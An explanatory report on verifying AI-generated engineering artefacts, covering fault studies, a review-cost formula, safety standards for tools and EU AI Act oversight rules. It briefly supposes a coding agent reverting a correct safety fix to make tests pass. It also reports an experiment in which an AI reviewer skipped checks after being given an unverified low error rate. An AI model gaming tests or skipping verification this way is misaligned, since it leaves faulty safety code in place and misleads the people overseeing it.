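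In a study of 157 programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, 27% had their main fault in how the program updated its outputs. Another 22% had errors in arithmetic or at boundaries, such as using "above 90%" instead of "at least 90%", and 16% did things at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The rest included mistakes in resets, starting values and stored information. A second person agreed with the category in 33 of 40 cases, so these shares are approximate.

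Many of the faults were temporary. In one task, GPT-4o had to shift four stored bits along by one place, but its program copied the new bit into all four. The outputs were wrong for two scans, then correct again after a reset cleared them. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 failures, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. The final reading may not show that a valve briefly opened when it should have been closed.

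Comparing outputs still doesn't show what happens to the equipment. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to a simulated plant, where a gripper takes time to close and a workpiece can fall behind. One program closed the gripper, waited for a fixed time and raised the lift. The commands were in the right order, but when the gripper was slow, the lift rose without the workpiece.

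GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs had to share equipment. In the hard cases that involved moving machinery, its programs broke a safety rule 65% of the time. The drop from easy to hard cases is large enough to matter, but these figures are not accident rates. The models had one attempt and no tools, and nobody has compared the simulated plant with real equipment.

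Kim and colleagues also found a fault similar to the tank fault. A system called Agents4PLC generated both a control program and the properties it had to satisfy. Both required a receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper could let go. In the plant, the receiver couldn't confirm this until the gripper had let go, so the program waited forever. The program passed all the generated property checks because the properties contained the same misunderstanding.

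A checklist might catch some of these errors. The one in *SemaPLC* (2026), another system for generating PLC code, covers control based on a faulty sensor and whether the equipment fails in the safe direction, both of which are relevant to the tank. However, the AI agent compares the code with the written requirement, so the checklist would help most if the pipeline gave the agent the owner's own words. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the system with GPT-4o, its checks accepted 75 programs, six of which failed the researchers' evaluation.

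### Hardware description code

Chip designers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, and software turns the description into a design for manufacture. Mistakes are expensive because nobody can change the wiring of a finished chip.

Zhang and colleagues sorted 306 faulty Verilog designs from five models by cause. Only 41 to 47 came from poor knowledge of Verilog (the paper's text and table disagree on the number). In the remaining 85% or so, the model had misread the description, misunderstood a circuit concept or faced an ambiguous request. The ambiguous requests include the contradictory task about signal changes, so some of these errors come from flaws in the benchmark. Three of the five models date from 2024. The newest, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, produced 17 of the faulty designs, compared with 89 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

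As models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors gets past the compiler. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, giving each ten attempts at each of 156 problems. Code from one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, failed to compile in 64% of attempts. For a version with extra training on hardware code, that figure was 5%, but the share of attempts that compiled but failed simulation rose from 24% to 28.5%. A typical failure of this kind is a counter that should run from 0 to 9 but continues to 10.

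The share of fully correct designs rose from 12% to 66% with such training, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it merely teaches models to compile seems too harsh. For a reviewer, it matters more that about 85% of the faulty designs compiled after the training, up from about a quarter before it. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with wrong control logic and wrong calculations the most common errors in almost all of its tasks.

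### CAD models

A computer-aided design (CAD) model is a digital description of a part or an assembly. AI models usually make one by writing a program that draws it. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), 151 of 468 attempts to model 13 parts failed. Of those failures, 95 produced no valid solid object, which is easy to notice. The other 56 produced a valid object with the wrong geometry. In most of these, an internal feature, such as a hole or the recess for a bolt head, was missing or the wrong size. A reviewer who looked only at the outside might approve such a part.

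*BenchCAD* (2026) finds that the types of error vary with the model. Recent large models that don't reason step by step tend to choose the right operation but get one number wrong, slightly misplace a feature, or alter the wrong one of several similar features. Reasoning models make fewer of these mistakes but have more trouble with changes that must match in several places. A wrong diameter in a CAD model is like a wrong tolerance in a specification, and a reviewer has to measure the diameter to find the error.

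Assemblies are harder because the parts also have to fit together. *MUSE* (2026) tested models on multi-part designs and found that far more programs ran than produced fully correct designs. The table compares this gap with those for other artefacts. The basic check is compilation for code, a valid solid for single parts, and a program that runs for assemblies. The last column is calculated from the other two.

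| Artefact | Model | Passed the basic check | Fully correct | Wrong, among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC code (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 97% | 84% | 13% |
| Hardware code (Liu and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 91% | 7% |
| Single CAD parts (*Done Is Not Correct*) | Several | 80% | 68% | 15% |
| CAD assemblies (*MUSE*) | GPT-5.5 | 77% | 35% | 55% |

The table shows that passing a basic check is much better evidence of correctness for some artefacts than for others. On these tasks, a Verilog design that compiled was usually right, but an assembly that the program could draw was more often wrong than right. The tasks differ too much for the table to show which kind of artefact is hardest in general.

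### Hazard analyses

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a system could cause harm. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), one such method, starts with the losses to avoid and works back to the control actions that could lead to them. For the tank, the loss is an overflow, and one unsafe action is leaving the valve open when the level readings are unreliable. An AI model that started from this loss might well find the "both" fault, but one that started from the generated specification could record an open valve with one failed sensor as normal operation.

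*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help write hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report released with unresolved validation errors. These hazards are useful as a checklist, but because they come from reasoning about how the tools could fail, they don't show how often a generated hazard analysis misses something important.

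### How the tank overflows

The accident that the tank's specification allows requires two sensor faults, and the controller can detect only one of them. Suppose the controller uses the higher of the two level readings, and dirt has jammed sensor B at 70%. B still sends a plausible number, so the controller doesn't treat it as failed. Nobody notices while sensor A works, because the controller still closes the valve when A reads 90%.

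At 2:00 one morning, the tank is 70% full and the level is rising by one percentage point a minute when sensor A loses power. The controller detects the failure. The owner's rule would close the valve immediately, but the generated specification doesn't close it for a single failed sensor, so the valve stays open and the controller relies on sensor B. B still reads 70% when the level passes 90% at 2:20, and the tank overflows at 2:30.

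The operator gets an alarm for sensor A but no high-level alarm, because the high-level alarm now depends on B as well. An operator who remembers the owner's original rule may assume that the valve has already closed. This might flood the pump room if the tank holds water, or cause a fire if it holds fuel.

Ordinary operation would probably not reveal the fault soon. If one sensor per tank fails detectably each year, and the other is stuck at a low reading on 1% of those occasions, a tank would overflow about once a century. A company with 20 such tanks would have its first overflow after about five years on average.

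After the accident, an engineer might change "and" to "or" only in the code. The test that expects the faulty behaviour would then fail, and a coding agent told to make every test pass might change the code back. The engineer therefore has to correct the word in the specification first, then the test and the code.

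## Deciding how much checking an artefact needs

In the invented example, the tank overflows because somebody skimmed a specification. A few minutes spent comparing it with the owner's request could have prevented that, but the team can't check every change that closely. With 200 changes a week, five more minutes on each would take nearly 17 hours, mostly on changes with nothing wrong. The team has to weigh the time it spends checking against the time it will lose to missed defects.

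Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, reduces this comparison to a short formula in *Counting the Bandages*. Most of the mathematics comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. A reviewer looking for a defect is roughly like a lookout scanning the sea, since neither knows whether there is anything to find.

### The formula

The calculation needs four numbers. The defect rate below is the tank team's, and the other values come from Lijo's own example.

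- *q* is the defect rate, the share of artefacts with a defect: 10%.
- *k* is the mean time a reviewer takes to find a defect that is there: 5 minutes.
- *R* is the cost of repairing a defect during review: 10 minutes.
- *c* is the downstream cost, the time an escaped defect takes up later: 600 minutes, or ten hours.

Suppose a change has a defect and the reviewer hasn't found it yet. Koopman's law assumes that the next minute offers the same chance of finding it, however long the search has already lasted. *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025), which covers searches by underwater robots, calls this a memoryless process. The share of defects still hidden then shrinks by the same proportion every minute, and the chance of detection after *V* minutes of checking is

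1 − exp(−*V*/*k*)

With *k* at 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of defects in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute later. To get the expected saving, multiply the chance that the change has a defect the reviewer hasn't found, *q* × exp(−*V*/*k*), by the chance of finding it in the next minute, about 1/*k*, and by the time an early repair saves, *c* − *R*. At the start *V* is zero, so checking pays only if *q* × (*c* − *R*)/*k* is greater than 1. In other words, the defect rate must be above

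threshold = *k*/(*c* − *R*)

For the tank team the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of changes had a defect, the team would do better to accept them all unread. At 10% it should check each change until the chance of an undetected defect has fallen to 0.85%, which happens after

best checking time = *k* × ln(*q*/threshold)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives a checking time of about 12 minutes per change, at which 1.7 defects escape in every 200 changes. The table compares this with other checking times. Its last column adds up the checking, the repairs and the later cost of escaped defects.

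| Checking time per change | Defects found | Escapes in 200 changes | Total cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | 60 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 7.4 | 28 minutes |
| 12.3 minutes | 92% | 1.7 | 18 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 98% | 0.4 | 22 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 99.8% | 0.05 | 31 minutes |

The best time isn't cheap. Twelve minutes on each of 200 changes comes to about 41 hours, roughly one engineer's whole week.

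### Better generators and easier checks

If the team switches to a generator that makes half as many defective changes, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes per change to 8.9, but 1.7 defects still escape in every 200 changes. At a defect rate of 1%, the best checking time is less than a minute, and 1.7 defects per 200 changes still escape.

This result follows because a sensible reviewer stops checking when the remaining risk equals the threshold. The threshold depends on *k*, *c* and *R* but not on the defect rate, so with a better generator the reviewer stops sooner, but the remaining risk is the same. Quality starts to improve only when the defect rate drops below 0.85%. Below that rate the reviewer does no checking and every defect escapes, but there are fewer of them.

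Making the output easier to check improves quality. If the reviewer could find a typical defect in two minutes instead of five, the threshold would drop to 0.34%, the best checking time would be 6.8 minutes, and 0.7 defects would escape in 200 changes. For the tank team, this would save more time and let fewer defects through than halving the defect rate would. One way to make a specification easier to check is to link each statement to its source sentence in the request.

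Both predictions follow from the formula. Lijo lists them as untested, meaning nobody has yet checked them against the work of real reviewers.

### What over-trust costs

Nobody can see the true defect rate, so reviewers act on their estimate of it. If a tank reviewer believes that 1% of changes are defective when the true rate is 10%, the reviewer will spend about 50 seconds checking each change. At that pace, the reviewer finds 15% of the defects, and about 17 of the week's 20 go into use.

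This reviewer spends about 41 fewer hours a week on checking and repairs than a reviewer who knows the true rate, so their timesheet looks excellent. But somebody else then spends about 153 hours dealing with the 15 extra defects.

If a reviewer underestimates the defect rate by a factor of *m*, the team loses *k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per artefact, provided the reviewer still does some checking. When *m* is 10, the loss is 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the rate by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes, so a team that is unsure of its defect rate should assume a high one.

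A reviewer can also check too little without misjudging anything. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh their own effort against their own gains and losses, which may differ from their employer's. Suppose a missed defect means ten lost hours for the plant but only half an hour of awkward explanation for the reviewer. Putting 30 minutes into the formula instead of 600 raises the threshold to 25%. At a defect rate of 10%, it would then be rational for this reviewer to approve everything unread, even knowing the true rate. In the paper's model, a tiny difference in how well workers detect errors can also decide whether they check the AI's work, accept it unread or do the task themselves.

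### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that an artefact has at most one defect that matters, that repairs introduce no new defects, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. Gan (2026) points out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that if false alarms carried no penalty, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. A team with many false alarms should count the time spent on them as part of the cost of checking.

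Lijo also assumes that the reviewer reads for the full planned time. If the reviewer stops at the first defect instead, the escape rate is 0.60% when 30% of artefacts are defective and 0.77% when 10% are, so a better generator lets slightly more defects through.

The exponential detection law is a bigger assumption. Even in military search, de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought it fairly realistic in many applications but saw "definite drawbacks" in others. One reviewer may need ten minutes to understand a design before finding any defects. Another may spot the easy defects at once and then make little progress. Lijo tried one detection curve of each kind, and with both the logarithmic formula failed and the escape rate varied with the generator's defect rate. The over-trust result held up better. Over-trust made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons and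 never had the opposite effect.

For generated specifications, the most serious problem is a defect that the reviewer has no means of finding. A reviewer with the tank's code and specification, but not the owner's request, could read for an hour without learning that "both" is wrong. Suppose 20% of the team's defects, or four a week, are like this. At the best checking time, escapes then rise from 1.7 to 5.7 in 200 changes. Reading for longer would reduce the 1.7 but not the other four. A generator with half the defect rate would cut total escapes to 3.7, so in this case a better generator does make the work cleaner. Giving the reviewer the request could cut escapes further, back to 1.7.

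### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs that another AI model had drafted. Each brief had nine figures from company filings. Some briefs contained a *seeded defect*, a fault inserted on purpose, which here was one wrong figure.

The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

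When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more at higher rates, but without the gradual increase that the formula predicts. In 96% of 120 reviews, it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. It looked up nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews at an error rate of 2%, and all nine lines in every review at rates of 10% or more.

Lijo then used 40 briefs, 12 of which had a wrong figure, and varied the error rate given in the reviewer's instructions. When told the true rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12 wrong figures. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine wrong figures. Under the stated time estimates, trusting the briefs too much saved about 21 minutes per brief but added 135 minutes of work later.

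The reviewer was just as good at recognising errors as before. It corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, and it missed errors only in reviews where it never looked up such a line. A warning didn't help much. Lijo repeated the test with the false 3% error rate and an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. A team setting up an AI reviewer would be wise to leave out any reassuring error rate that nobody has measured.

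The experiment was small and used only one reviewer model, which was told its costs in advance. Human reviewers rarely know their costs so exactly, and they get tired, so the results may not carry over to them. The experiment also couldn't test the prediction that better generators leave the escape rate unchanged, because nine lookups could find every error. Lijo discloses that Claude helped design the tests, run them and write the paper.

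### Sorting artefacts into tiers

Few teams know *k* or *c* well enough to calculate a separate checking time for every change. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, built a similar cost model for reviews and tests and noted that the data for such models are hard to obtain. His practical version groups defects into types and uses figures from past projects. A team can similarly sort its artefacts into a few tiers according to four properties.

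*Severity* has the largest effect on *c*. In Wagner's model, the later cost of a defect also depends on the chance that it ever causes a failure. Suppose an overflow would take 2,000 hours of work to deal with. If the fault stayed in place, a company with 20 of the invented tanks would almost certainly have an overflow eventually, so *c* is about 120,000 minutes. With the other numbers unchanged, the best checking time rises from 12 minutes to 39.

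*Reversibility* lowers *c* only if somebody notices the fault in time. The team could restore the previous version of the controller in minutes, but the tank's defect has no visible effect until a sensor fails.

*Ease of checking* determines *k*. An artefact that a reviewer can compare line by line with its source takes less time to review than one whose effects appear only when several parts work together. An artefact that is hard to check may also contain more defects that reading will never reveal.

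*Novelty* affects how well the team knows *q*. A defect rate measured on hundreds of routine edits is weak evidence about the pipeline's first attempt at valve logic. For new kinds of work, the team should assume a high rate. Showing that a rate is below 0.85% would take several hundred clean audits.

The table turns these properties into a rule. Where to draw the lines is a matter of judgement.

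| Tier | What a missed defect could do | Tank example | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Waste less than an hour, with effects the team can undo | A new column in the weekly water-use report | Automated checks, with a person reading a random sample |
| Standard | Waste hours or days, without lasting harm | Code that stores old level readings | A person compares each change with the request, for roughly the time the formula gives |
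| Strict | Injure someone, or do damage that nobody can undo | The valve rule, with its specification and tests | Somebody who didn't write the request checks each artefact against it, and the team tries every sensor failure on a test rig |

An artefact moves up one tier if it is hard to check or of a new kind. The size of a change doesn't matter here, since the fault in the tank example is a single word.

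Meta already uses a much more detailed scheme, called RADAR, which lets some code changes go into use without human review (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). A machine-learning model scores every change by how likely it is to cause an incident. For most AI sources, a change qualifies only if its score is in the safest 20%, but the limit is 50% for sets of AI instructions with strong safety records. Meta also requires each set of instructions to have gone 60 days without causing an incident, and excludes some sensitive code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law. An approved change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

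RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the reversal rate and one-fiftieth of the production incident rate. But Meta chose these changes for their low risk, so it would expect fewer incidents even if the automated review did nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. They also report that safety did not decline when Meta relaxed one cut-off from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but they give no separate incident rate for the newly eligible changes. The scheme shows that tiers can work at a large scale, but not that Meta has set its cut-offs in the right places.

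Regulators tend to put more weight on severity than the cost formula does. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which covers software used to make medical devices, advises companies to consider failures that are "reasonably foreseeable (as opposed to likely)", such as a power cut. Software counts as high-risk if a foreseeable failure could compromise safety, even if that failure is rare.

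A later check can lower the tier. In one of the FDA's examples, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is intermediate if a qualified person inspects the materials before use, and high if the software does the inspection as well. A team relying on a later check should make sure it can catch the fault in question, since the tank's tests came after its specification but shared its mistake.

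### When a cost model is the wrong tool

The formula is unreliable for rare catastrophes. Suppose the tank holds fuel and a fire could do damage equivalent to a million hours of work. With the other numbers unchanged, the best checking time is only 70 minutes, after which about one change in 12 million should still have a defect. That result isn't credible, because the calculation assumes that every extra five minutes removes the same share of the remaining defects, however few are left. But reviewers sometimes misunderstand a design in a way that more reading won't fix.

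Testing can't confirm such a low rate either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

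Numbers are still useful in safety work. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, the figure helps to show that they have reduced a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A measured failure rate is useful evidence when the tolerable rate is high enough to test. But the product of a tiny probability and a huge loss, neither of which the team can measure, is a poor basis for deciding how long somebody should spend reading an artefact.

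There is also a moral objection to the formula. It adds up minutes regardless of whose they are, so time saved for the team can offset harm to a plant worker who had no say in the decision. For the fuel tank, the team should first decide which outcomes it will not accept and then add protection that doesn't depend on the generated code. A separate float switch that cuts power to a spring-closed inlet valve at 95% would stop the overflow even if every reviewer had missed the word "both".

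## What safety standards and law require when a tool writes the artefact

A team that builds safety-related products can't base its checking on cost alone. Aviation, car making and industrial control each have a standard for safety-related software, and these standards also cover the tools that engineers use to write and test it.

A faulty tool can put an error into the product, as when a compiler mistranslates a line of code, or hide an existing one, as when a test tool reports a pass for a test that never ran. The standards differ in detail but share the principle that engineers need evidence about a tool to the extent that its errors could do either of these without another check catching them. EL-Sayed (2024) writes in *IEC 61508*, a set of slides from the testing company UL Solutions, that the company using a tool is responsible for qualifying it, though suppliers can provide some of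 the evidence.

### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion document on tools. Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, explains that a tool needs qualification when engineers use it to meet one of DO-178C's objectives without verifying its output. The amount of evidence required depends on the tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The TQL depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the software's design assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would have minor effects.

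| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could miss an error, and engineers use its result to drop or reduce other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could miss an error, but replaces only the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

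If an AI model writes level A flight-control code and nobody verifies it, the model falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-1. A tool that only runs tests and compares the results needs TQL-5. If the engineers stopped reviewing the code because the tests had passed, the test tool would fall under criterion 2 and need TQL-4.

Other industries can use DO-330 too. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document*, an industry that adopts it has to define its own criteria and decide which level each tool needs.

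### Car software

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, has engineers give each tool two ratings. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it couldn't. Tool error detection measures how confident the engineers are that something will prevent or detect the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes this confidence as high for TD1 and medium for TD2, with TD3 for all other cases. Together, the ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

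| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL1 is the best result, though the numbering can be misleading. Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence that needs no further qualification, and TCL3 as a low level.

At TCL2 or TCL3, engineers have to qualify the tool. EL-Sayed lists four methods: showing a long record of successful use, testing the tool against its requirements, evaluating how the supplier developed it, and developing it to a safety standard. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains that the recommended combination depends on the TCL and the safety level of the application, and that the same tool can receive different ratings in different projects.

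A generator of safety-related code is rated TI2 in any project, but it can still reach TCL1 if other checks are very likely to detect its errors. An engineer would struggle to show this for a check that finds 60% of defects, like the one in the invented tank example.

### IEC 61508 and the tank controller

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, so it is the one most likely to apply to the tank. It sorts offline tools, which engineers use during development, into three classes. The definitions and examples in the table come from EL-Sayed. The last column also draws on AbsInt, a supplier of code-analysis tools.

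| Class | What the tool could do | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Contribute nothing to the executable code, directly or indirectly | Text editor; requirements tool that generates no code | A justification for choosing the tool |
| T2 | Fail to reveal a defect, but not directly create one in the code | Test generator; static analyser | A specification of the tool's behaviour |
| T3 | Contribute to the executable code, directly or indirectly | Optimising compiler | A specification, and evidence that the tool meets it |

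The tank's code generator belongs in T3 because its output becomes the controller's code. The test generator belongs in T2 because a wrong test can hide a fault but doesn't directly change the code. Here one agent writes both the code and the tests, so the team can't count the tests as an independent check on the code.

The specification writer is harder to classify, but T3 seems the better choice because an agent in the tank pipeline turns the model's specification into code, so the model contributes indirectly to the executable code. A model that only drafted requirements for human programmers would resemble the requirements tool in T1, and the team could use it without qualification. That is worrying, because the word "both" entered the tank project in the specification. EL-Sayed similarly criticises the standard for demanding no risk analysis or protective measures for T1 tools, even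 if their errors affect safety.

Suppose an engineer checks every change to the valve rule against the owner's request and tests the compiled controller on a rig with each sensor failed in turn. The generator stays in T3, because the class depends on what the tool could do. But the team can manage without full evidence about the generator, since the standard also provides for effective measures against failures that a tool's faults could cause. If the engineers drop both checks, they can't justify using the code, because they have neither the evidence nor the measures.

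The third edition of the standard may make the value of an independent check more explicit. EL-Sayed presented the edition's scheme in November 2024, and the final text may differ. The scheme rates error detection as TD1 if a check on the tool's own input or output finds the errors, TD2 if a check on something derived from that input or output finds them, and TD3 if there is no such check. This rating, the tool's type and its impact on safety together determine the required qualification level, from 1 to 4 or none. The table applies the scheme to the tank, assuming a safety impact of 2 or 3 on a scale of 4.

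| Tool and safety impact | Engineer compares output with the request (TD1) | Rig test only (TD2) | No independent check (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generator, impact 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| Code generator, impact 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test writer, impact 2 | None | 1 | 1 |
| Test writer, impact 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the checks are dropped, a generator with an impact of 2 goes from no required level to level 2, for which the scheme highly recommends a record of successful use. A generator with an impact of 3 goes to level 3, for which the highly recommended evidence includes a specification of the tool and verification against it. An AI generator is unlikely to have either.

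### Why an AI generator is hard to qualify

An AI generator has no equivalent of the written C standard, because such a document would have to define the right code for any request an engineer might type. A team could write a narrower specification, for instance that the output always compiles and calls only approved functions, but the tank's faulty code would satisfy it.

EL-Sayed notes that IEC 61508 requires engineers to qualify each new version of a tool. AI suppliers often replace their models within months, sometimes before a careful qualification could finish. A team that runs a model on its own computers can keep the same version for years, but it would also have to freeze the model's instructions, the documents it looks up and the other tools it calls, because a change to any of these can alter the code.

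The output also varies from one run to the next, so the evidence has to be statistical, and collecting it takes a lot of work. EL-Sayed gives a formula for software that relies on its record of use. For 95% confidence, the software must run without failure for about three times the average time to failure its makers claim.

The same arithmetic applies to generated changes. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one change in 1,000 is defective, the tank team would need about 3,000 consecutive changes without a defect, each checked by someone able to find defects. At 200 changes a week, that would take 15 weeks, and the team would have to start again with each new version of the model. The invented generator, with its defect rate of 10%, would probably produce a defect within the first ten changes.

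A model's popularity is a poor substitute for this record. Few of its users work on safety-related code, and a defect that nobody notices will look like a success.

### Verifying the output or qualifying the checker

The simplest response is to treat the generator as unqualified and verify everything it writes. Safety engineers already do this with human programmers, checking their code rather than qualifying them as tools. Under DO-178C, full verification removes the need to qualify the generator. Under ISO 26262, it can support a TCL1 rating if the checks are good enough.

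This approach saves only writing time. All the checking still has to be done, and there is more of it if the model produces more code. The approach also depends on reviewers who keep looking for defects after seeing hundreds of correct changes, which automation bias makes harder.

A developer can qualify the checker instead of the generator. A checker can be a small program that has a complete specification and always gives the same answer for the same input. Qualifying it also takes less evidence. At level A, DO-178C requires TQL-1 for a generator whose output is not verified, but only TQL-4 or TQL-5 for a checking tool.

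The owner's rule for the tank's valve gives eight cases, because each of the two sensors either works or has failed and the level is either below 90% or not. The checker would run the generated code on every case and compare its command with the owner's answer. The faulty code would fail the two cases in which the level is below 90% and only one sensor has failed. An engineer could read the whole checker in a few minutes, try it on deliberately faulty controllers and reuse it unchanged whenever the team updates the generator.

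The checker is only as reliable as those eight answers, so somebody has to take them from the owner's request and not from the generated specification. The eight cases also leave out a sensor stuck at a plausible reading, and they can't test anything that depends on timing. If the checker examines only the source code, a fault introduced by the compiler could still get into the controller, so the rig test remains useful. An AI model could check a wider range of changes, but it would be as hard to qualify as the generator.

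A sensible team would probably use both approaches. It could qualify small checkers for the few rules that prevent serious harm, and have people verify the rest of the safety-related code.

### What regulators have published

The rules for tools in aviation and car making are older than AI code generators. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* refers developers of airborne software to DO-178C's section on tool qualification. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises DO-330, which dates from December 2011. A company may use a different method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves the method. The ISO 26262 ratings above come from the 2018 edition. A team should ask its certification body about newer guidance on AI before relying on these documents alone.

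The FDA's 2026 guidance for medical device makers also gives credit for later checks, but it covers production software, not generators that write the code inside a device.

The European Union changed its rules on AI in products in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). AI in aircraft and cars will mostly come under the laws for those industries, which will later include requirements matching those of the EU's AI Act. AI in medical devices comes under the Act more directly. These changes concern AI that is part of a product and don't settle how to qualify a tool that writes ordinary code.

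### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The system must also reach its users in a form that enables overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026.

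Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily protect someone from it. A supplier could warn a reviewer about automation bias and still leave them with 200 changes to approve in a week. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. It may have a use listed in Annex III, such as certain uses in employment, education or biometrics. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment.

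A code generator usually fits neither description. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a safety component as part of the regulated product, but the tank's generator stays in the engineers' office when the controller goes to the plant. The controller itself is probably not an AI system, because it only compares readings with fixed rules. This conclusion is an inference, since the draft never mentions code generators. The draft also quotes a definition of "safety component" that the July regulation has since amended. The new definition is meant to be narrower, so it is even less likely to cover a code generator.

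There are exceptions. An AI model that ran inside the controller and decided when to close the valve could be a safety component. A coding tool that also rated its users' performance at work could be high-risk under the employment heading in Annex III.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines require human oversight for high-risk systems, but having it doesn't change a system's high-risk classification. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, a reliable independent check can spare a team from having to qualify its tool.

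Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products covered by Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices.

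The regulation also moved machinery to Section B, so most of the Act, including Article 14, doesn't apply to it directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the Commission is due to set separate AI requirements for machinery by 2 August 2028. If the tank's owner buys a pumping machine with AI in its safety controls, those requirements will matter more than Article 14.

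## Setting up automated checks

The faulty controller in the invented tank example passes all its team's automated checks because the tests take their expected results from the faulty specification. Automated checks are still worth having, since they can examine all 200 of the week's changes without taking up a reviewer's time. A team should usually run the fastest checks first, so that they catch a misspelt name before an hour-long test starts.

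The gates below are listed roughly from least to most work. The order can vary, since proving one small rule may take less work than building a simulator for a whole plant.

### Gates that need no expected results

Compilation takes seconds, and in many languages it includes a *type check*, which rejects text where the code needs a number. A separate tool does this in Python. A team can make type checks stricter by giving different quantities different types. If the tank's level in percent and its volume in litres have separate types, code that compares the two won't compile. Passing these checks shows that the parts of the program fit together, but the program may still do nothing useful.

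A *dependency check* compares every outside package with an approved list and with public records of security faults. It stops invented packages and unexpected versions. It can't show that the code uses an approved package properly, or that the package has no unreported faults.

Static analysis is the last of the checks that take few resources to run. A clean result means the code contains none of the patterns in the tool's rules. No general rule would flag the tank's condition, because joining two sensor readings with "and" is often correct.

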